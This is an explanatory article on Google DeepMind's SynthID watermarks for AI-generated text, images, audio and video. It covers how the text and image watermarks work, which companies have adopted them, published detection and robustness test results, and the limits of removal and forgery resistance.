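# SynthID: Google DeepMind's watermarks for AI-generated text, images, audio and video

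## What SynthID marks, and how it differs from AI detectors and signed metadata

SynthID is a family of watermarking systems that Google DeepMind began releasing in August 2023. Each system hides a signal in AI-generated images, video, audio or text. People do not notice the signal, but a matching detector can recover it. Google watermarks the output of its own generative products, and a handful of other companies, including OpenAI, have adopted the image and audio versions.

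SynthID uses two different techniques. For images, video and audio, a trained neural network makes changes that are too small to see or hear. Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID instead uses a method called tournament sampling to influence how a language model picks each next word. Both techniques are meant to record provenance, or where a piece of content came from, including which system made or edited it.

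### Classifiers, signed records and watermarks

The best-known tools for checking whether a picture is AI-generated are classifiers. Developers train them on many examples of human-made and machine-made content to score how artificial a new item looks. Anyone can run a classifier on any item without cooperation from whoever made it, but the score depends only on how closely the item resembles those examples. A common complaint, found in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), is that classifiers often do well only on particular tasks and can label a person's writing as a machine's.

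Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) add in *SynthID-Image*, DeepMind's paper on the image system, that even a perfect classifier would show only that a model made a picture, not which model or whose. They also expect detection to get harder as generated images improve. Google has an interest in criticizing the alternative to its own product, but that doesn't affect the point about origins.

Signed metadata records a file's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an industry standard for attaching these records, called Content Credentials, to files. A record can include which tool created the file, how it was edited and who vouches for this information. Readers can use its cryptographic signature to confirm who issued it and detect tampering.

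The company that runs an AI model embeds the watermark in the content itself, and the detector searches only for that signal. AIhub's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (June 2025) gave the example of ChatGPT, whose output Google's detector would not flag because OpenAI did not use the mark. The detector now flags ChatGPT images made since OpenAI joined the scheme in May 2026 because they carry the mark, however artificial or realistic they look.

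### True and false positives

Classifiers and watermark detectors both make mistakes, so researchers measure their accuracy with two rates. For a watermark, the true positive rate is the share of watermarked items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked items that it wrongly flags. The detector flags any item that scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A true positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one wrong flag per thousand unwatermarked images.

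A detector needs a very low false positive rate when few of the images it checks are watermarked. Suppose a website checks a million images, of which 10,000 carry a watermark, with a detector that catches 99% of the marked ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,900 marked images and 9,900 unmarked ones, so half of its flags are wrong. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags only 990 images, and about ten in eleven flags are right.

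A watermark detector's true positive rate also covers only images that were given the watermark. A detector could catch 99% of those and still fail to flag most of the AI images on the internet. Unmarked AI images don't count as misses for the detector, but they would for a classifier, which is meant to recognise AI content in general.

### One image, a screenshot and a re-upload

An image made in ChatGPT comes with a signed C2PA record attached to the file and a SynthID watermark in the pixels. When someone takes a screenshot of the image, their phone creates a new file from what is on the screen. The new file lacks the C2PA record, which was stored alongside the pixels in the original file, but it still has the watermark because the watermark is part of the picture.

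The friend then posts the screenshot on a social network, which shrinks and compresses it. Posting it would probably have destroyed the metadata even if the screenshot hadn't. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format among the things that can strip or break metadata. Compression and resizing also weaken a watermark, but DeepMind built SynthID to withstand ordinary amounts of both, and the detector usually still finds it.

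So a stranger who downloads the picture and submits it to OpenAI's verification page may find a SynthID mark from OpenAI but no Content Credentials. The stranger learns that the picture passed through an OpenAI tool, but not when, or whether the model produced the whole street or only raised the water in a real photograph. Google's detector has the same gap. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports a sample result stating that the media "was made or edited with Google AI".

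Part of the reason is that a media watermark has little room for data. It can carry a payload, a string of bits that can show, for example, which company's model made an image. SynthID-O, the version of the image watermark that Google offers to outside partners, can carry 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. That is about 17 letters of plain text, enough for an identification number but not for an editing history.

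This is why companies use both C2PA metadata and SynthID. OpenAI reasons that the C2PA record supplies the detail, while SynthID preserves some signal if the record is lost. Google also combines them. In November 2025, it began attaching C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model, which already carried SynthID (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

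The watermark can in principle also help recover the lost record. C2PA normally ties a record to its file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's exact data, so the hash stops matching if anyone alters even one pixel. A "soft binding" instead uses something that survives alteration, such as a watermark. The company stores a copy of the signed record in a database and hides the record's identifier in the image. Someone who later finds the image without its record can read the identifier with a detector and look up the record. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes this as a way to restore missing metadata.

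This lookup only works if each item has its own identifier, someone maintains the database, and the person checking has access to it. A payload that only names the company isn't enough. For SynthID, this still looks more like a plan than a service. In ElevenLabs' announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher calls adding SynthID to C2PA's list of soft bindings an exciting possibility.

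Gowal and colleagues also explored fingerprinting, a fallback that needs no hidden signal. The company computes a compact numerical summary of every image it generates, stores the summaries and compares later images against them. False matches and storage costs both increase as the database grows, so the researchers suggest keeping summaries for a limited time. They see fingerprinting mainly as a complement to the watermark. If a forger copied the watermark onto a real photograph, the photograph would still have no matching entry in the database.

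### From a test release to a public website

Google DeepMind announced SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a test release. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it went to a limited set of customers who used the image generator Imagen on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Google DeepMind extended SynthID to AI-generated audio, including music, in November 2023, earlier than many timelines state. On 14 May 2024, the company announced watermarking for text in its chatbot Gemini and for clips from its video model Veo. It released the text system's code that October.

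Gowal and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that SynthID was marking all of Google's AI-generated imagery. PPC Land notes some deliberate exceptions, such as flat-colour logos and nearly uniform pictures, where a mark would be visible. Google has also used visible watermarks, which it began letting users remove in August 2026. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the invisible watermark stays.

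Google began applying SynthID marks long before the public could check for them. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website for checking files, but only journalists, media professionals and researchers could join the waitlist. From 20 November 2025, anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google added video checks to the app that December and began extending verification to Search and Chrome in May 2026.

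On 7 October 2026 Google opened the detector website to everyone. It takes images, video and audio. Visitors must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and the terms forbid bulk checking by software. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes a warning from the site's front page: "This is not a general AI detector."

Google has published a running total of marked items along the way, but it has changed what it counts.

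| Date | Total | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion | "pieces of content", not further defined | Kohli |
| October 2025 | over 10 billion | images and single video frames | Gowal and colleagues |
| November 2025 | over 20 billion | "pieces of content" | Kohli and Richardson |
| May 2026 | over 100 billion | images and videos, with 60,000 years of audio counted separately | Rijo |
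| October 2026 | over 180 billion | images and videos, with 240,000 years of audio counted separately | Constantin |

The two totals from 2026 use the same unit, so they can be compared. The number of watermarked images and videos rose by some 80 billion in under five months, or more than half a billion a day. Audio quadrupled in the same period. The apparent tenfold jump from May 2025 to May 2026 is harder to interpret. Gowal and colleagues count each video frame, so a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second would add 240 to their total. If the "pieces of content" counted in 2025 also included frames, images and videos actually grew more than tenfold. None of the later figures covers text.

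The totals also count marks that Google and its partners applied, whether or not they were still readable after the file was shared. Google reported in October 2026 that Search, Gemini and Chrome together handled more than a million verification requests a day, which is roughly one for every five or six hundred new marks.

### Which other companies use the media watermark

The chip maker Nvidia came first, and by Kohli's account it began using SynthID in early 2025 on videos from a preview version of its Cosmos model. OpenAI followed on 19 May 2026 with images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and it added audio on 31 July. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Kakao (2026), the South Korean company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, committed to marking output from its Kanana image and video models in the second half of the year, planning to start with a KakaoTalk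 feature that turns users' pictures into short videos.

ElevenLabs has also adopted SynthID, starting with speech generated by users of its free service, and plans to extend it to the rest of its audio. Apple has yet to follow. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, named Apple as a partner alongside the other four in July 2026, and in October Google promised detection of Apple's marks "soon". OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs have each described their use of SynthID in their own announcements. The evidence for Nvidia and Apple is weaker because it comes from Google.

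ElevenLabs was on Google's list of SynthID adopters in May and July 2026, but it is missing from the companies whose media the October website can recognise. The reason is probably technical. ElevenLabs' help page *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome "cannot yet detect" the marks in ElevenLabs audio, and directs users to the company's own detector. A company can therefore use SynthID without appearing on Google's October list.

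In other cases too, companies using the SynthID brand have had separate detectors. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out that Gemini recognises only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's page recognises only marks from OpenAI's. Before October 2026, someone with a picture of unknown origin had to try one company's checker after another. The new website's main practical advantage over the earlier tools is that it reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

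These partnerships cover images, video and audio. For text, OpenAI uses its own system, textGrain, which it introduced for users in the European Union in October 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

### Which Gemini text carries a mark

Google has made clear that it watermarks some of its AI-generated text, but not whether it watermarks all of it. The May 2024 announcement covered the "Gemini app and web experience", and Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page refers more broadly to watermarks across its generative AI consumer products. Neither phrase obviously includes the API, the paid interface that other companies' software uses to send prompts to Gemini and receive text.

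In 2026, a developer of a small European game asked on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer needed to know because EU law requires a machine-readable mark on generated text. A respondent first said that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. After checking with "the team", the same respondent said that API text did carry SynthID, as did text from Google AI Studio, the company's workbench for developers.

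Other developers asked for written confirmation, with model names and starting dates. They were told only that Google applies SynthID "across multiple modalities" of its models and does not publish activation dates for each model, and were referred to a general resource centre for official documents. The correction may well be right, but Google has not confirmed it there for any particular model.

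Developers can't settle the matter by testing either. The game developer had found no provenance metadata in a live API response, but that doesn't show whether the text was watermarked, because the watermark would be in the choice of words. When Kohli announced the detector website in 2025, users were going to be able to upload text, but the version that opened to the public in October 2026 does not accept it. According to the last forum reply, Google offers no public tool that can check text from its hosted Gemini models.

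## How the text watermark works, and what tests of it show

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the software makes that pick. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), the Google DeepMind team that built it, describe it in full in their *Nature* paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The method needs no change to the model's training, and the detector can work without the model.

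### How a knockout tournament picks the next word

For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key. A hash turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed for the step.
2. From the seed, it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each token in every round of a tournament. These scores are called g-values. On average, half the vocabulary scores 1 in any round, and a new seed reshuffles which half.
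3. It draws the contestants at random using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can fill many places. A tournament of m rounds needs 2^m contestants, or eight for three rounds.
4. It pairs the contestants at random. The one with the higher g-value for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion contestants for every token. The software can instead adjust the probabilities directly. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses this adjustment as multiplying a token's probability in each round by 1 + g − μ, where g is the token's g-value and μ is the combined probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1.

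Suppose the model is choosing between "big" and "large", each with a probability of 0.5, and the tournament has a single round. The seed gives "big" a score of 1 and "large" a score of 0. "Large" can then win only if both words drawn for the match are "large", which happens a quarter of the time, so the chance of "big" rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Anyone with the key can later recompute the seeds and g-values from the text alone. The simplest detector averages them over all T tokens and m rounds:

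Score(x) = (1 / mT) · Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is its seed, and gₗ is the g-value for round l. The writer of an unmarked text chose the words without regard to the key, so the g-values behave like coin tosses and average about 0.5. The average should be higher for a marked text.

In the "big" and "large" example, the expected g-value of the chosen word is 0.625, which is 0.125 above the average for unmarked text. Over 200 such choices, the score of an unmarked text has a standard error of about 0.035, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. An unmarked text would score that high only a few times in 10,000. For a single round, the general formula for the expected g-value is 0.5 + 0.25(1 − Σp²), where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula.

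### Why predictable text is hard to mark

The strength of the signal depends on entropy, or how uncertain the next token is. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, the same formula gives an expected g-value of just 0.505. The two tokens drawn are nearly always the same, so that token wins whatever its score. Reaching 3.5 standard errors would then take about 128,000 tokens instead of 200. Code and short factual answers are therefore hard to mark, because a programming language often allows only one next symbol and a question about the capital of France has one right answer.

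Extra rounds add evidence, but less each time. After one round, the odds between "big" and "large" are often already 75 to 25, which leaves less choice for the next round. The expected g-value in a second round is about 0.61. Chen and colleagues proved that this expected value never rises from one round to the next. When they tested 250-token texts from a small Llama model, going from 20 rounds to 30 raised the detection rate only from 88.2% to 88.4%.

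### Why each match has two contestants

The watermark makes "big" more likely under some seeds and less likely under others. A seed that gives "large" a score of 1 and "big" a score of 0 cuts the chance of "big" to 0.25, while seeds that give both words the same score leave it at 0.5. Averaged over all seeds, the probability of "big" is still 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues call a method with this property non-distortionary, and they proved that the property holds for any set of probabilities when each match has exactly two contestants.

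It fails with three, which is clear when the choice is less even, such as between a common word with a probability of 0.9 and a rare one with 0.1. The table gives the common word's chance of winning a single match under each equally likely combination of g-values.

| g-value of common word | g-value of rare word | Two contestants | Three contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
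| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.882 |

With two contestants, a good seed raises the common word's probability by 0.09 and a bad one lowers it by 0.09. With three, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so the rare word appears more often than the model's original probabilities would produce. But three contestants also make the watermark stronger, and would have raised the probability of "big" to 0.875 instead of 0.75. SynthID-Text supports both versions, and Google chose the two-contestant one for Gemini.

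Averaging over seeds also requires the seeds to vary. If the same four tokens recur in a response, they produce the same seed and favour the same words, which can push the text into a loop. The software therefore keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used and picks the next token without watermarking when one recurs. The detector skips those positions.

With this safeguard, the probability of any single complete response stays the same when averaged over keys. This isn't guaranteed for a set of responses. Google's key stays fixed, so when many people ask similar questions, the watermark makes their answers somewhat more alike. Remembering contexts across responses would reduce this effect, but it would make the watermark harder to detect and take more computing.

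### Effects on quality and speed

Google tested the watermark on Gemini users before adopting it. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a drop in quality, though thumbs-up ratings can miss subtle factual errors.

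Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller, more detailed test. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a Google model that anyone can download. The raters showed no significant preference for either kind of answer in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The watermark also adds little time to text generation. On Gemma 7B, it raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The added computation doesn't grow with model size, so the percentage should be smaller for larger models. In *TextSeal*, a paper on Meta's rival text watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar overhead of 0.4% to 1.1% for SynthID-Text with ten rounds.

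Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday published an outside test of the open-source version in *Watermarks Without Verification* (September 2026). They gave two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, 500 open-ended questions each. For every question, they generated one marked answer and two unmarked ones that differed only in their random seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much the text varies between ordinary runs.

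The watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. With the watermark, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama. A new seed alone changed it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge rated most pairs of marked and unmarked answers as ties and gave the marked answers an overall win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

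Nemecek and colleagues then tested the models on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. With Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked ones. With Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. That 3.1-point drop was statistically significant, and its margin of error extended slightly beyond the five-point limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the results equivalent.

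The mathematical guarantee is only that results stay unchanged on average over many keys, so a loss on one model doesn't contradict it. Sander and colleagues saw a drop of one or two points on code with their own non-distortionary watermark, which was within the variation they got by changing seeds and keys. Still, a larger test would matter more to programmers than to essayists.

### How often the detector finds the mark

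Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with Gumbel sampling, an earlier non-distortionary method that combines each token's probability with a keyed pseudorandom number and picks the token with the highest result. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts of the same length. Its advantage was larger when the model had less choice of words.

Sander and colleagues at Meta got the opposite result. They found that TextSeal, their watermark based on Gumbel sampling, was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at the same level of variety between responses. However, they tested SynthID-Text with two to 20 rounds and a plain statistical test, while Google had generally used 30 rounds and a trained detector.

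Google's "Bayesian" detector is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a new text carries the mark. Sander and colleagues object that it gives no guaranteed false positive rate. If a detector simply averages the scores, unmarked text behaves like coin tosses whatever its subject, so a statistician can calculate how often it will cross a given threshold. A trained detector's scores depend on the examples it learned from, and Meta's team found the scores much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

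Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold by experiment, so that 1% of a set of human-written answers scored above it. This is a fair way to compare watermarks, but the 1% false positive rate may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as legal contracts or poems. That is a serious objection if a school or court wants to use the result against someone. Google's method also includes scores whose error rate can be calculated, and its detector can leave uncertain texts unclassified. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has disclosed how it calibrates the detector for its own products.

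Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average and got low detection rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. At 400 tokens, they detected 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. A trained detector would probably have done better.

For code, they reported the AUC, which is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for code was only 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

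Chen and colleagues detected the watermark much more often in prose. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected it in 75% of 150-token texts and 94% of 250-token texts from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and in nearly as many from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Differences in the models and prompts probably explain much of the gap. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark. Detection rates from small models may therefore overstate how often the watermark can be detected in Gemini's text.

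### Edited, paraphrased and translated text

Each seed depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word can spoil the evidence from that word and the next four. Light editing leaves many more runs of words intact than a full rewrite does.

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), Han, Li and colleagues measured how changes that keep a text's meaning affect the watermark. They used 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts of 200 tokens each, and a small model with 1.3 billion parameters.

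| Change to the marked text | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Paraphrase, strongest setting tested | 89.5% | 23% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Pasting into ten times as much other text | 99.5% | 53% |

Han and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test to get the best overall balance of errors, so the false positive rate changes from row to row. At the threshold used in the last row, the detector flagged 99.5% of the watermarked texts but also more than half of the unmarked ones. Replacing words with synonyms weakened detection the least, even when many words were replaced.

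Chen and colleagues held the false positive rate at 0.1%, which makes their detection rates easier to compare. Their detector caught 94% of unaltered 250-token texts, 81% after random word replacements and 52% after translation into another language and back. It caught only 13% and 9% after two kinds of machine paraphrase.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the mark, and tests show that this happens even in longer texts. In a test in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, the AUC fell to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens, according to *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024). Jovanović and colleagues ran their own tests on texts of about that length, and more than 90% of their attempts to remove the mark succeeded. They counted an attempt as successful only if the paraphrase kept the meaning and the text passed as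 unmarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Forging the watermark, so that other text passes as marked, was much harder. Jovanović and colleagues succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with more than 80% for some earlier watermarks. A larger effort raised the success rate to 15%, but Google's trained detector reduced it to 5%. Forged texts also contained statistical traces that could identify them as forgeries.

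Part of this contrast comes from the four-token context. A shorter context would let more of the mark survive editing but make the pattern easier to learn and copy. Google's choice protects better against someone falsely attributing a text to Gemini than against someone hiding that Gemini wrote it.

### What Google released, and what it kept

Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it would open-source the text watermark that summer. It released the code on 23 October, the same day as the *Nature* paper. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024) contains code for watermarking the output of two models, Gemma and GPT-2, and for detecting the watermark with the plain average, a weighted average or the trained detector. Users must train the detector themselves for each key, but the release of its code weakens a complaint by Sander and colleagues that Google had not open-sourced it.

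The code is under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The other materials, including the ratings from the 3,000-question test, are under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Google DeepMind describes the code as a reference for researchers and directs companies to a production version in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library. Other developers can therefore adopt the method with their own keys. Anthropic has based the watermark in its newer Claude models on the method.

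None of this lets an outsider check whether Gemini wrote a particular text. The release explains how to turn a key into g-values, but Gemini's key is secret. With any other key, the detector would compute unrelated g-values, and even a long Gemini response would average about 0.5, like unmarked text.

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model watermarks its text by analysing many of its responses. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on the Gemini 1.5 API and found no reliable evidence of a watermark, which matched Google's statements in 2024 that it watermarked text only in the Gemini app and website. The result doesn't show whether Google's newer models apply a watermark, and the test can't identify the source of a single essay or email.

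## How the image, video and audio watermarks work, and what they survive

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and software can shift most of them slightly without anyone noticing. The hard part is finding a pattern of shifts that a detector can still read after someone has cropped, compressed and filtered the picture. DeepMind uses two neural networks for this, which Gowal and colleagues describe in the SynthID-Image paper.

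### How two networks learn the mark

The first network, the encoder, takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical copy that contains the mark. The second, the decoder, takes any image and returns a score, which should be high if the mark is present. During training, software applies random edits to marked and unmarked images and checks how well the decoder tells them apart. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the errors. The mark's pattern emerges from this training rather than from an engineer's design.

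Gowal and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation over the encoder f and the decoder g:

min E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random edit and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The function d measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

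### Why Google marks images after generation

Some other watermarks are added while the model generates the image, and a few of them provably don't reduce image quality. DeepMind rejected this approach because such a mark depends on the design of one image model. Each new model might need its own detector, and anyone checking an image of unknown origin would have to run every detector. An encoder that works on finished images can mark the output of any model. Google can also repair it, update it or switch it off without changing the image models, and can offer it to other companies.

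The encoder always changes the image, so the image loses some quality, even if nobody can see the loss. The encoder also adds a delay because it can't start until the image is complete. DeepMind aims to keep this delay under 10% of the generation time.

Detection speed matters even more, because Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, with search engines and social networks checking most of what people share. Some watermarks added during generation are slow to detect because the detector has to run the image-generation process in reverse.

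### Invisibility, robustness and payload

A stronger mark survives more editing and can carry more data, but it is easier to see. Because the problem would be trivial if visible marks were acceptable, DeepMind treats invisibility as the main constraint and, within that limit, tries to maximize the mark's robustness and the amount of data it carries.

The limit is tighter for some pictures. A photograph of a forest can hide small changes that would show up in a flat-coloured logo or a smooth gradient. Training the encoder to keep its marks invisible on the hardest pictures weakens them overall, so leaving a few of those pictures unmarked allows stronger marks on the rest.

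Reading a watermark's payload is harder than detecting the watermark, because a single wrong bit changes the message. If a decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits of a SynthID-O payload correctly only about a quarter of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and added redundancy can correct some of them, but longer messages are still more likely to be misread.

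DeepMind therefore gives the decoder a separate score for detection. An image can register as marked even if its payload is too damaged to show which company's model made it. Detection is also more reliable with the separate score. After the harshest combinations of edits, the detection rate for SynthID-O was 98% with the score and about 92% when DeepMind counted correct payload bits instead.

### How the detector decides

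A neural network's scores don't behave like coin tosses, as the g-values of unmarked text do, so DeepMind can't calculate the error rate from a formula. It instead compares each new score with the scores of images that it knows to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of unmarked images in the comparison. If n is 999 and none of them scores as high as the new image, the p-value is 1/1000. A detector that flags only images with a p-value of 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in a thousand, on average.

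In a second comparison, the detector counts how many images known to be marked score at least as low as the new one. Suppose ten of 999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new image, and 30 of 999 marked images score at least as low. The two p-values are 1.1% and 3.1%. If the cutoff for both is 0.1%, the detector can't rule out that the image is marked or that it is unmarked, so it abstains. Popular Science's *Google made an invisible watermark for AI-generated images* describes a similar middle category in the 2023 release, which showed a warning when it had "possibly" found a mark.

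As with Google's trained text detector, the error rate may not hold for images unlike those in the comparison set, such as scanned drawings when the set contains only photographs. If the detector starts making mistakes on a new kind of picture, DeepMind can respond quickly by updating the set, without retraining either network.

### How SynthID-O performed in DeepMind's tests

DeepMind tested robustness on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. It compared SynthID-O with seven versions of published watermarks, using 30 everyday edits such as rotation, cropping, photo filters, added text and compression. One round applied each edit at a random strength, and the other used the harshest setting in each edit's range.

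Each method had to use one threshold for all the edits, which is realistic because the person running a detector doesn't know how a picture has been edited. DeepMind set the threshold so that the average false positive rate was 0.1% at the harshest settings.

SynthID-O found 99.72% of its marks at those settings. The next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything (WAM), found 83.37%, missing about 60 times as many. At random strengths, SynthID-O found 99.98% and WAM found 90.62%. The table shows the true positive rates at the harshest settings for these two and for StegaStamp, an older research system.

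| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 84.00% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Added text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reduced quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.38% | 100.00% |
| Cropping, rotation and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.04% | 15–16% |
| Combinations of edits | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27–28% |
| All 30 edits | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |

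All three methods performed well against noise, overlays and compression. They differed mostly on spatial changes and on combinations of edits, which are common when people crop a picture, filter it and post it again.

StegaStamp also had the most visible marks. DeepMind collected 10,000 human ratings per method, half for marked images and half for unmarked ones. The 1,000 test images came from Google's Imagen model and covered 25 categories, including portraits, logos and pixel art. Raters looked for flaws in one version at a time, since ordinary users don't have the original for comparison. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. Two rival methods did well on automated measures of quality, but people rated them poorly.

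DeepMind's staff use a stricter test during development. They see the marked and unmarked versions side by side, can zoom in, and try to pick the marked one. The target is for them to be right 40% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These are strong results, but DeepMind ran the tests and chose which edits to use and how severe they could be. It had also trained its networks on a wide range of edits, and it says earlier researchers often overlooked simple ones such as flips and small rotations. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because Google offers SynthID-O only to partners. The version that marks Google's own images may perform differently.

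The robustness test also used only photographs, while the visibility test included many harder kinds of picture, so the results don't show how well an invisible mark on a logo or a pencil drawing survives cropping. The main tables cover only everyday edits and give no success rates for deliberate attacks.

### How it has performed in public use

There is less evidence from outside DeepMind, but it supports the finding that the mark survives ordinary sharing. In the summer of 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* attributes the detection to the mark's ability to survive screenshots.

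In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* reached the conclusion in its title. A French article with a near-identical headline, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, calls the watermark particularly resistant to edits and compression. Neither article replaces a large independent test that measures the false positive rate.

Google's detector may have produced false positives. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that it labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The politicians' denials don't prove that the images were free of AI edits, and five cases can't establish an error rate.

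Other errors may have come from the chatbot that reports the result. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about an image the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said the image carried signs of Google's AI tools, but in a third test it said Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes Gemini contradicting its own earlier result for the same video and apparently mixing up results within a chat. A language model can misreport a correct reading, so these cases are weak evidence about the watermark itself, but they matter to anyone who relies on Gemini for an answer.

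Partly edited images are harder to check. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that the detector can identify which regions of such an image carry a watermark. Very small edits may go undetected. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour of a small flower in the background of a photo. For checks in Gemini, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises users to crop screenshots tightly and avoid collages.

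### Removal and forgery

Removing the watermark from an AI-generated image harms the people the image deceives and anyone it falsely depicts. Forging a watermark on a real photograph harms the photographer, the company whose model appears to have made the image, and anyone whose evidence the forgery discredits, such as protesters with a genuine picture of police violence.

Removing a watermark leaves a checker with a missing mark, which is weak evidence anyway, whereas forging one produces a positive result that looks authoritative but is wrong.

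Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind similarly says in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* that "a technology like this will always be attacked."

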